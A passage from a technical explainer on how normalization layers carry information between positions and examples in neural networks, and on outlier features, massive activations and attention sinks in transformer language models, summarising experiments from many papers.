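The third column shows that networks with instance or group normalization hardly need the wide field, because a network trained without the added layers gets most of the same context through its normalization statistics. The last column makes the wide field look essential in every network because deleting layers from a trained network also deletes the normalization inside them, which disrupts a route that the remaining layers relied on. On real human DNA, which Tian spliced so that the population changed along the sequence, deletion overstated the value of the wide field by a factor of 16.

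This channel causes problems in microscopy, where images are often too large to process whole. Software cuts them into overlapping tiles, marks the cells or other structures in each tile and joins the results. According to *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (2025), instance normalization makes the prediction for each pixel depend on the whole tile, so no amount of overlap removes the seams completely.

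Streaming audio systems have a related problem. The live version of Conv-TasNet, a network for separating voices, pools its statistics over the past only, which keeps future sound out but doesn't limit how far back the network's context extends. Tian examined thirteen published models from genomics, sleep research, video and speech, but only two had such a channel, in the form of a layer that pools current statistics along the sequence at test time.

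### Diffusion planners

A diffusion planner generates a robot's entire path, a sequence of states, the way an image diffusion model generates a picture. The planner in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) uses a U-Net, a convolutional network that shortens the sequence in stages and then expands it again. The paper credits the U-Net's limited receptive field for stitching, the ability to combine parts of different demonstrations. If one demonstration goes from A through B to C, and another from D through B to E, a planner that can stitch may produce a path from A through B to E. A network whose outputs depend only on nearby states can make each piece of a path fit its neighbours, but it can't easily reproduce a whole demonstration.

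The U-Net also contains group normalization, which pools statistics along the path. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that this undermines the explanation, because it lets distant states influence one another. Their experiments show that this kind of layer can carry information past a receptive field, but they trained only the small networks described above. They did not test whether this happens in a planner or whether it harms stitching.

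The standard U-Net stitches poorly when demonstrations are scarce. In *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, Clark and Shkurti (2025) trained planners on 316 demonstrations of a maze with 705,421 possible routes. They counted a route as new if no single demonstration passed through all of its intersections. None of the U-Net's routes were new, compared with about 80% of Eq-Net's, a network they built from small filters that doesn't shorten the sequence. Using more large filters in Eq-Net reduced the share to 51%, and using fewer raised it to 97%.

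A narrow receptive field helps stitching, but Clark and Shkurti found that the U-Net's field covers the whole path. They attribute this to the stages that shorten the sequence rather than to normalization. This is plausible, since their maze plans had only 128 steps and a few such stages could cover them. *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025) still describes a U-Net as completely local. Tian measured receptive fields of 22 to 768 positions, depending on the network's depth, in a U-Net that computes normalization statistics separately at each position. Pooling the statistics along the sequence extended the field to all 4,096 positions at every depth, so normalization would matter most in shallow networks and for long plans.

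Information about position can also prevent stitching. When Clark and Shkurti tested Eq-Net on pairs of starts and goals that no demonstration had connected, it succeeded about 84% of the time. Adding an explicit signal for each state's position in the path reduced this to 13%. The networks in the noise experiment recovered the same kind of information, position in the sequence, through normalization. Retraining the planner's U-Net with normalization statistics computed separately at each position would help show whether position information from normalization also prevents stitching there.

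A channel between positions may have little effect on a network's output. With 10,000 demonstrations, the U-Net also produced new routes, and training made its output in the later denoising steps depend mostly on nearby states, although its architecture still allowed distant states to affect one another.

### Matching images by their batch

Batch normalization pools over examples as well as positions, which can defeat the purpose of a training task. The clearest case comes from contrastive learning, a way to train image networks without labels. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, describe it as looking something up in a dictionary. The training program takes two random crops of one image, alters their colours, and has the network turn each crop into a vector. One vector is the query q and the other is its matching key k₊.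 The dictionary also contains keys from many other images, and the loss is

L = −log [exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/τ)]

where the sum runs over all the keys and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the query is more similar to its own key than to the others. The matching has no use in itself, but researchers expect that a network will need to represent what an image shows in order to do it well.

Batch normalization can give a network an easier way to match a query to its key than by using the image's content. MoCo, built by He and colleagues, split each batch of 256 images among eight processors, and each processor normalized its 32 images separately. If the query and its key are processed alongside the same 31 other images, similar statistics affect both vectors. The other keys in MoCo's dictionary come from earlier batches with different statistics, so the network can identify the right key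 by its statistics.

The shared information that makes communication possible here is the other 31 images, rather than the stretch of noise used in the noise experiment. The statistics are what He and colleagues call a "signature" of the group. The network's matching accuracy quickly rose above 99.9%, but its features soon became worse for recognizing what images show.

To fix this, they shuffled the images among the processors before computing the keys and restored the order afterward, so that each query and its key were normalized with different images. The network could then learn useful features and still benefit from batch normalization. Since only the grouping had changed, the improvement is strong evidence that the shortcut depended on shared statistics.

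*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (Wu and Johnson, 2021) reviews other ways researchers have closed the same route. Two related systems, SimCLR and BYOL, compute statistics across all processors, so every image in the batch shares the same statistics and they no longer single out a small group. Another system uses layer normalization, which never mixes examples. Some systems compute one of the two vectors with averages from earlier batches, so the current batch's statistics can't affect both.

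### Labels and neighbouring regions

Ordinary training with labels can have the same problem if the examples in a batch are related. Wu and Johnson trained an image classifier on batches of 32 that always contained two images from each of 16 classes, so each image shared its label with exactly one other. The classifier did well on new images in batches with the same pattern, but badly on random batches or when it used fixed statistics. Normalizing the two halves of each batch separately, with one image per class in each half, removed the pattern from the statistics and solved the problem.

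Object detectors create such batches without anyone arranging them. Mask R-CNN picks out hundreds of regions in a photograph, and a part of the network called the head then classifies each region. Regions of the same photograph have a lot in common, and the head normally normalizes them together. Wu and Johnson added batch normalization to the head and measured average precision, a score for which higher is better:

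| Regions normalized together in training | Statistics at test time | Average precision for boxes |
|---|---|---|
| From one image | fixed | 30.7 |
| From one image | computed from the test image | 41.5 |
| From two images | fixed | 40.1 |
| From two images | computed from the test image | 41.3 |
| Shuffled among processors | fixed | 41.7 |
| From all images in the batch | fixed | 41.7 |
| No normalization | none | 41.1 |

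The first two rows use the same detector and differ only in the statistics used at test time, so the detector had learned to detect objects but depended on statistics from the image it was processing. Computing these at test time is legitimate here because a single photograph supplies hundreds of regions. Shuffling the regions during training removed the dependence.

Wu and Johnson attribute the low score of 30.7 to leaked information, but their results don't fully separate this from a simpler cause. The statistics of one photograph can differ greatly from the average over many, so fixed statistics may give the later layers values unlike any they received in training, even if the original statistics held no useful information about the labels. Shuffling corrects this mismatch as well as the leak. Even with the leak available at test time, the detector scored no better (41.5) than one trained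 without it (41.7).

### Fixed statistics at test time

With batch normalization, this channel usually disappears after training, when fixed averages replace the batch statistics. The derivative ∂zₜ/∂xₛ is then zero whenever s ≠ t, and parameters that had adapted to changing statistics receive constants. Instance and group normalization keep the channel at test time because they still compute statistics from the current input.

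In Pfrommer and colleagues' localization task, a network with batch normalization could locate positions far beyond its receptive field. It did this with sequences of 250 numbers in batches of four, even though the other three sequences disturbed the shared statistics. When the researchers substituted fixed statistics, which can't carry information between positions, the network lost this ability completely.

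This may help explain why batch normalization performs badly when it pools only a few images. In one of Wu and Johnson's tests, a classifier that normalized two images at a time in training had an error rate of 35.5% with the usual running averages and 32.0% with more careful ones. Wu and Johnson report a further improvement of about 6.5 points from using the statistics of small batches at test time. The usual explanation is that the statistics of two images differ too much from the fixed averages used at test time. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that the classifier also loses a channel between distant parts of the image. Their noise task shows that this can happen, but they didn't measure how much it contributes in a real classifier.

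Some systems recompute batch statistics on new data after training to adapt to changed conditions, and Tian points out that this restores the path between positions. Engineers who work with small batches often replace batch normalization with group normalization, which usually makes the path permanent in a convolutional network.

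## Outlier features and massive activations in transformers

Language models normalize each token's vector separately, so RMSNorm can't pass information between tokens the way group normalization passes it between positions in an image. Within a token's vector, however, one large coordinate still changes how much RMSNorm scales all the others. Most trained transformers contain such coordinates, in two forms that are easy to confuse: outlier features and massive activations.

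An outlier feature is a dimension of the residual stream whose values are far larger than those of other dimensions at most tokens. Massive activations are extreme values that appear in a few fixed dimensions at only a few tokens, usually the first token or a delimiter such as a period. In a table with one row per token and one column per dimension, an outlier feature is a column of mostly large values, while a massive activation is a single cell with an extreme value.

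### How researchers told them apart

Researchers observed both forms before anyone distinguished them. As Qiu and colleagues recount, studies in 2021 found a few dimensions with unusually large values in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Researchers mostly blamed the learned weights and biases of layer normalization, and later work connected the outliers with the attention that special tokens receive. In 2022 the developers of LLM.int8(), a method for running language models in 8-bit arithmetic, described dimensions that were large at most tokens in any text. Qiu and colleagues think BERT's outliers mostly correspond to massive activations, which would mean the two lines of work largely studied different phenomena.

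In an online discussion, one commenter guessed that some GPT-2 models use a direction of very large magnitude in the residual stream to preserve information about scale after layer normalization, and compared this to the droplets in the image generator StyleGAN.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguished massive activations from outlier features. They counted a value as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeded 100 and was at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, such values occurred only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or newline. A short text produced about 40,000 activations in one layer, of which at most four were massive. The largest magnitude was 2,622, and the median was 0.2.

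LLM.int8() defines an outlier feature as a dimension whose activation magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens. By this definition, LLaMA2-7B had 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B had 25. None of these dimensions had massive activations.

A single dimension can be an outlier feature and also hold a massive activation. In Qwen3-235B, Qiu and colleagues found massive activations above 1,000 in dimensions 1806 and 1423 of the first token, and dimension 1423 was also large at most other tokens.

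Massive activations are still common in newer models, although their size varies widely. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models on the same 5,000 texts and found that 20 met the 2024 criterion. The largest activation was 696,320, in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, compared with 132 in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

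Chen and colleagues measured a peak activation of 43,008 in the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, but Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in GPT-OSS. Averaging over layers, as Qiu and colleagues did, can't explain the difference, because a value of 43,008 in just one of a few dozen layers would still put the average above 1,000. Qiu and colleagues may have used a different size of model or texts that didn't trigger the spike.

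### Outlier features and scale

Qiu and colleagues call outlier features residual sinks. They explain them by outlier-driven rescaling and cite StyleGAN's droplets as a precedent.

Suppose a token's vector has 2,048 coordinates, all with magnitude around 1 except for one outlier. If the outlier is 45, the root mean square is about 1.41, and RMSNorm scales the ordinary coordinates to about 0.71. Doubling the outlier to 90 shrinks them to about 0.45, a reduction of more than a third.

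An outlier with a constant value can also preserve information about the size of the other coordinates, as the coordinate of 10 did for (3, 4) and (6, 8). This is closer to what the online commenter meant, whereas Qiu and colleagues emphasize that the outlier changes the size of the other coordinates. In both cases the outlier carries information about scale but little about the text itself, because the same dimensions are large whatever the input.

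The very small learned scales on outlier dimensions support this. In a 24-billion-parameter model, dimension 304 was consistently the largest. Its learned scale was far from 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004, while the scales of most other dimensions stayed close to 1. In the example above, the division reduces the outliers of 45 and 90 to about 32 and 40, and a learned scale of 0.004 then reduces them to 0.13 and 0.16.

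A tiny learned scale could also mean that the outlier arose by accident and training lowered the scale because later layers do better with the outlier suppressed. The outlier's persistence counts against this explanation. Training could have removed it from the residual stream once, but instead it remains there and is suppressed again after each normalization. This would be expected if the outlier were useful for its effect on the normalization's denominator, though suppression may also simply have been easier to learn by gradient descent. To separate these explanations, Qiu and colleagues also ran experiments that clipped the outliers or supplied the rescaling by other means.

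Outlier features and massive activations also seem to depend on different parts of the transformer. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model without softmax attention, its massive activations disappeared but its outlier features remained.

### The life cycle of a massive activation

A transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the largest activations through both kinds of block in the Llama and Qwen models. These activations jump in one or two early feed-forward blocks, called "step-up blocks", and stay almost level through most of the network. They vanish near the end, where "step-down blocks" add values of the same size and opposite sign.

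| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that create the spike | Blocks that cancel it | Share of the vocabulary that spikes in first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 | 99.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 | 99.65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 | 99.93% |

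Even-numbered blocks are feed-forward and odd-numbered blocks are attention, so a feed-forward block creates the spike in all six models. Llama 2 7B's block 4 is in the second layer, where Sun, Chen and colleagues also first saw massive activations in that model.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

A feed-forward block in these models computes

F(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

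where h is the token's vector after RMSNorm, the three W's are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x)) acts as a soft switch: it returns nearly x when x is large and positive, and nearly zero when x is large and negative.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU returns its input almost unchanged for spiking tokens in Llama 2 7B. The size of the spike then follows in four steps.

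1. Without SiLU, entry i of the product is (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h), where gᵢ and uᵢ are the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up.
2. Output dimension k is a weighted sum of these entries, Fₖ = Σ wₖᵢ (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h), with weights from W_down. Every term multiplies h by itself, so Fₖ is a quadratic function of h.
3. Any such function is a sum of terms λ(s·h)², where the directions s have length one and are perpendicular to each other. In the dimensions that spike, one term is far larger than the rest, which leaves Fₖ ≈ λₖ(s·h)².
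4. RMSNorm gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates. (The learned scale can be treated as part of W_gate and W_up.) If θ is the angle between h and s, then s·h = √d · cos θ, and squaring this gives

Fₖ ≈ λₖ · d · cos²θ

The last line of the derivation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues has √d · cos θ, but this appears to be a misprint because the previous line contains the square.

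The square makes the block very selective. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a vector unrelated to s typically has a cosine of about 1/64, so d · cos²θ is about 1. For a vector with a cosine of 0.9, it is about 3,300. If λ were 0.8, for example, the unrelated token's output would be about 0.8 and the aligned token's about 2,650. If the response were proportional to cos θ instead of its square, the aligned token's output would be only about 58 times as large as the unrelated token's.

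This also explains why several dimensions spike together. Their dominant directions s are nearly the same, so one token triggers all of them at once. Each dimension has its own λₖ, but they share the factor d · cos²θ, which cancels in the ratio of any two spikes. That ratio therefore stays the same from token to token even if the spikes' heights change.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models with other designs in place of this block. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard model and 3,369 with an older feed-forward block that doesn't multiply two branches together. It was still 688 when each feed-forward block was a single linear layer, and 637 when attention layers replaced the feed-forward blocks. In the last two designs, the large values built up gradually over many layers. So a quadratic amplifier makes the jump sudden and large, but training can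 produce large values without one.

### A single gating channel

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that SiLU returns its input unchanged by comparing its input and output for first tokens in six models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the cosine similarity was 0.97 and the output's norm was 81% of the input's. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the similarity was 0.23 and the output's norm was 16% of the input's. They concluded that the assumption is roughly true only in LLaMA-2-7B.

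Their own explanation starts from one coordinate, or channel, of the feed-forward block's input. Call its value x and hold the other coordinates fixed. As x grows, SiLU either closes for a given entry or passes a value proportional to x, depending on the sign of the gate weight. The other branch also grows in proportion to x. The open entries therefore grow as x² and the closed ones drop out, which leaves

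F(h) ≈ x² · Σ αⱼωⱼ

Here ωⱼ is the j-th column of W_down, rescaled to length one, and αⱼ depends only on the learned weights. The output is still quadratic, but this no longer requires SiLU to leave every entry unchanged.

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the decisive channel is 894. In one example of five random tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the others. The first token's other channels were all below 2 in magnitude. A single column of W_down accounted for 99.98% of the squared coefficients in the sum, and that column already has the shape of a massive activation. The spike is therefore approximately that column multiplied by a number that depends on x².

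To test whether the channel causes the spike, Mao and colleagues gave the feed-forward block random vectors containing a few large values. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest value into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or 1742. They found such a channel in all six models, although its position differs. Its value must be strongly positive in three of the models and strongly negative in the other three.

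A large value in this channel is enough to trigger the spike, but it may not be necessary. Mao and colleagues also overwrote the channel at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured that token's share of attention in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 at every setting down to −2.5, including zero, and fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Either other channels can trigger the spike when this one doesn't, or the token can attract attention without the spike.

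The normalization before the feed-forward block helps produce the large input. Dividing by the root mean square gives all token vectors the same length, but the learned scale then makes some longer than others. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, where massive activations appear in layer 7. In that layer, the first token's vector is concentrated in dimensions with large learned scales, so it leaves RMSNorm much larger than other tokens' vectors. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block, which then does most of the amplifying, is the main source of the massive activations and that RMSNorm mainly regulates their size.

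### Why almost any word spikes in first position

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in each model's vocabulary at the start of a text. Over 98% of the tokens produced a spike there but rarely did so later in a text, so whether a spike occurs depends far more on the position than on the token.

In these models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's softmax weight on itself is exactly 1. For that token, the attention block simply multiplies the normalized vector by a matrix that is the same for every text. At any later position, the output is a mixture that depends on the preceding words. Training can therefore adjust the matrix to turn first tokens toward the direction s that triggers the amplifier.

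A fixed matrix can send most words in the same direction only if it amplifies something their initial vectors have in common. The few exceptions fit this idea. They are mostly rare characters from less common scripts, and their vectors have hardly changed from their random starting values, probably because they seldom occurred in training. They may therefore lack whatever the other words share.

Delimiters reach a similar state in a different way. Their initial vectors point in nearly the same direction as RMSNorm's learned scales, so they come out of the early normalization layers unusually large. This makes several attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) concentrate on the delimiter itself, regardless of the preceding tokens. The delimiter is then almost as isolated as a first token, and the same matrices turn it toward s.

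Sun, Chen and colleagues point out that the first token is a useful place to store a spike because it is the only token that every other token can attend to. They also suggest that models can store spikes at delimiters with little loss because delimiters carry little meaning. Some models also put massive activations on words such as "and" and "of", which fits this suggestion.

### The plateau and the cancellation

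After the step-up block, the spike survives because each block adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the existing values in place. The middle blocks typically add values to the spiking dimensions that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those already there. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* confirms the role of this addition by removing it. Massive activations still formed in early layers but largely failed to persist through the network.

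The same 2026 paper also describes ResNet18, an image classifier in which the large values grow gradually from layer to layer rather than jumping suddenly.

The plateau isn't inevitable either. Some recent models use full softmax attention in only some layers and linear attention in the rest. Linear attention takes less computation because it keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the token that received the most attention across the layers of such models. With one full-attention layer in twelve, the token's largest value peaked directly before a full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases. Between peaks, the models with 1.3 billion parameters kept on average only 7% to 27% of the peak height. With one full-attention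 layer in three, they kept 78% to 93%, close to an ordinary transformer's plateau.

Su and colleagues then trained new models with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late position, and the peak moved with the layer. This is good evidence that the peak depends on full attention and not on a particular depth. In trained models, deleting only the four largest values at the input of each full-attention layer lowered average accuracy by 22% to 64% of its normal level. The same pattern of peaks occurs in 12 released models with up to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear.

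A plausible reason for the cancellation near the end is that a language model has to predict the next word after every token, including the first. If the spike were still present at the final RMSNorm, the first token's normalized vector would be nearly the same for every word, and so would the prediction. The token's own information stays in the residual stream because the blocks only add to the stream. Once the step-down blocks remove the spike, normalization no longer shrinks that information to almost nothing.

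### From a word to a constant

Typical values from LLaMA2-7B show what happens to a spiking token in between. Its two massive activations average about 2,557 and −1,507. If the other 4,094 coordinates have a size of about 0.5, the root mean square is 46.4, and RMSNorm's division produces

2,557 → 55.1

−1,507 → −32.5

0.5 → 0.01

After normalization, a spiking token's ordinary coordinates are about a hundred times smaller than those of other tokens, which are around 1. This is the collapse described earlier, and it makes the vectors of all spiking tokens nearly identical. Attention then computes nearly the same vectors from each of them, which helps produce attention sinks.

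Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model needs the exact values. They changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tests:

| Change to the massive activations | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.95% | 71.94% |
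| Set to zero | 36.75% | 37.50% |
| Set to their average over 100 texts | 68.94% | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. The model therefore depends on the massive activations, but they don't need to vary with the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to biases, the learned constants that many layers add to their output. Massive activations act as constants of this kind, but the model recomputes them from its stored parameters for each text.

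The collapse after zeroing the four numbers exaggerates how much they matter on their own. Without the two spikes, the root mean square in the example falls from 46.4 to 0.5, and the token's other coordinates come out of RMSNorm about 90 times larger. Every later layer then receives input unlike any it received at that position in training. The test shows that a trained model relies on the constant, but a model trained without it might work well.

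*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests another explanation, that the spikes are a side effect of using one residual stream for both intermediate work and the final answer. The paper describes models with 160 and 290 million parameters and a separate, protected channel for the answer. During training, the same outlier formed again at the first token inside the protected channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made it stronger. The paper takes this as evidence that the outlier has a function. The result counts against that explanation, but a side effect of something else, such as the optimizer or the attention design, could reappear in the same way.

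The height of a spike is a poor guide to its importance. Once the normalized vector is nearly constant, making the spike ten times taller barely changes it. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues switched off weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, the spike reached 12,275, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, and the model predicted text slightly worse. Longer training has no consistent effect on spike height. In the same experiments, doubling the training text lowered the spike from 3,818 to 1,848. In Ling-mini, which Chen and colleagues surveyed, the spike rose from 7,648 to 10,240 as training went from 5 trillion to 20 trillion tokens.

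### The cost for low-precision arithmetic

Outliers make it harder to quantize a model (store its numbers with fewer bits) because the largest value sets the spacing between levels. With 8-bit integers and one scale for a whole layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation of 2,622 puts the levels 20.6 apart, so every value smaller than 10.3 rounds to zero. The hundredth-largest activation is 10.6, so all but about a hundred of roughly 40,000 activations become zero. If the scale only had to reach 45.7, the tenth-largest value, the levels would be 0.36 apart and more than half the activations would stay nonzero.

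The two kinds of outlier need different remedies. Massive activations affect few tokens, so giving each token its own scale limits the damage to those tokens. This doesn't help with outlier features, which appear at nearly every token. A separate scale for each dimension would help, but a matrix multiplication adds the dimensions together, so the scales can't be undone afterward. SmoothQuant, a widely used method, avoids this problem by dividing the large dimensions by a constant in advance and multiplying the matching weights by the same constant. Other methods rotate the vector, which spreads an outlier over many dimensions.

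Some loss remains even with finer scales. Qiu and colleagues quantized a 24-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, using a format that gives each small group of weights its own scale. The model had few massive activations but still had outlier features. Its average score over 11 tests fell from 52.71 to 50.89, and its score on school mathematics problems in several languages fell from 59.27 to 51.85.

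## Attention sinks

An attention head's softmax weights must sum to one even when no token it can attend to is relevant. The head can still add almost nothing to the residual stream if nearly all its weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero. This is the usual explanation of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. In language models the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists other sinks with equally little content, such as the separator marks in BERT's input and patches of plain background in image transformers.

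### The score a sink needs

Suppose a head can look at 1,000 tokens: a sink and 999 others, each with a score of 0. The others contribute exp(0) = 1 apiece to the softmax denominator, or 999 in total. To leave them only 1% of the weight, the sink must contribute 99 times as much:

exp(z) = 99 × 999 = 98,901, so z ≈ 11.5

Suppose an attention sink receives 99% of a head's attention. If the sink's value vector is zero and the others have length 1, the head's output has length at most 0.01. The score required for this rises slowly as the text gets longer, because softmax exponentiates scores. With a million other tokens that all score 0, the required score is about 18.4.

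The sink's value vector has to be short for this to work. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, no value vector is longer than V, and the output is no longer than δ, then

length of the sink's value vector ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01, V = 1 and δ = 0.02, the limit is about 0.03.

Attention can produce a short output without a sink if the other tokens' value vectors cancel. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) rules this out by assuming that these vectors all have a component of at least c > 0 in a common direction. If the sink's value vector is zero and the output's length is at most δ, the other tokens together receive at most δ/c of the attention weight.

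### One key for every query

To compute its scores, a head multiplies each token's normalized vector by learned matrices to produce a query and a key. The score that token i gives token j is

zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of coordinates in the head's queries and keys. A third matrix produces the value vector. For the first token to be a sink, its key must match the queries of thousands of different words.

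Massive activations make an attention sink easier to learn, because after RMSNorm the first token has nearly the same few large coordinates in any text. Its key is therefore close to a fixed weighted sum of a few rows of the key matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations usually lie in a subspace of only one or two dimensions. Training can align queries with this nearly fixed key, and the value matrix has to map only one vector close to zero.

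Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B has a much smaller norm than the average key. It still gets the highest scores because the angle between it and the queries is small.

In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) showed that a head can make every query match the first token's key best if every other token's vector has a negative cosine similarity with the first token's. The head can project all tokens onto the first token's direction, where that token is positive and the rest are negative, and then flip the sign of the queries. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, the cosine similarity between the first token and the others never rose above zero in their sample.

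The resulting scores hardly depend on the query. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) appended 128 random tokens, one at a time, to a short phrase and gave each version to the language model OLMo-7B. The scores for the first token varied much less than the scores for ordinary words.

### Evidence that sinks switch heads off

Researchers named attention sinks in 2023 while trying to run language models on endless streams of text. To save memory, they kept the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts, this worked until the first few tokens dropped out of memory. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, then rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens permanently in memory solved the problem.

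The worked example suggests why the damage was so severe. Deleting a sink that holds 99% of the weight makes every other weight 100 times larger, so a head that was adding almost nothing now adds a full-sized average of irrelevant tokens.

Gu and colleagues counted a head as a sink head if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B were sink heads on ordinary text, and 91% were on random sequences of tokens. The share fell to zero when the sequence was one token repeated. Every position then has the same vector as the first, including the massive activations, so the attention spreads out.

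They also trained small models with 60 million parameters. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, but not when the training text was too limited. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. Longer training seems to strengthen sinks. In the 7-billion-parameter models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, doubling the amount of text raised the share of sink heads from 46.0% to 63.3%.

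The most direct test of the softmax explanation is to drop the rule that attention weights sum to one. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. They also tried dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum, which restores the rule.

| Parameters | Attention weights | Sum to one? | Sink heads | Loss (lower is better) |
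|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | softmax | yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 60 million | sigmoid, divided by the sum | yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| 60 million | sigmoid | no | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| 1 billion | softmax | yes | 45.11% | 3.07 |
| 1 billion | sigmoid | no | 2.46% | 3.10 |

The two small sigmoid models differ only in the division, so the rule accounts for nearly all the sinks there. The sigmoid models without sinks predicted text about as well as the softmax models, which suggests sinks are useful mainly because of the rule. The massive activations disappeared along with the sinks.

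Where attention collects also depends on the length of the value vector. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a fixed value vector. Attention moved to that key when the vector was zero, but mostly returned to the first token when the vector was long.

Guo and colleagues studied what a head does when it isn't attending to a sink, which the results above don't show. They trained a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward block on artificial sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one is drawn according to character-pair frequencies in Shakespeare's text. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger.

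The attention head handled the copying, and the feed-forward block handled the pair predictions. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character and copied it. Everywhere else, it attended to the start token, a special marker at the beginning of the sequence. Removing the head's output ruined the copying but left the pair predictions intact. Removing the feed-forward block's output made the pair predictions nearly random.

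Guo and colleagues call such a head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere, and found a similar head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. Its attention pattern was varied on computer code, but on Wikipedia it attended almost entirely to the first token. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. This is good evidence that one head can switch between doing useful work and adding nothing, although other heads may switch under conditions that are harder to identify.

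### When softmax makes a sink necessary

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that, for one kind of task, softmax models have no good solutions without sinks. Sinks in those models therefore can't be explained by gradient descent favouring them over other good solutions.

The task resembles the behaviour of a head in Gemma 7B that acts on apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. Each input is a sequence of at least four vectors, and each vector has at least five coordinates:

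1. The first coordinate marks the start token, the second marks a single trigger at a random later position, and the third marks every other token.
2. The remaining coordinates hold random content, drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. For the start token they are zero.
3. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the vectors so far, including the trigger's but not the start token's. At every other position it must output zero.

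The loss is the largest error at any position of any possible sequence. For a model with a single softmax attention layer, the theorem states that for any small ε and δ there is a loss threshold η. If the model's loss is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every position except the trigger puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the start token. The theorem applies to any such model that is accurate enough, regardless of how it was trained.

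The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a position other than the trigger gives some of its attention to ordinary tokens but outputs zero. Ran-Milo uses short sequences to show that the tokens' contributions can't cancel, so the value matrix must map those tokens to nearly zero. But the same matrix has to carry their content when a trigger follows. Two sequences with different content would then give almost the same output at the trigger, although their correct averages differ. The start token can receive attention without this conflict because the average never includes it.

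For models with several layers, the guarantee is weaker. If the trigger is at position 3 or later, with probability at least 1 − δ some layer has a sink at some position other than the start and the trigger. The theorem doesn't identify the layer. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, at least one head had no sink while others had strong ones.

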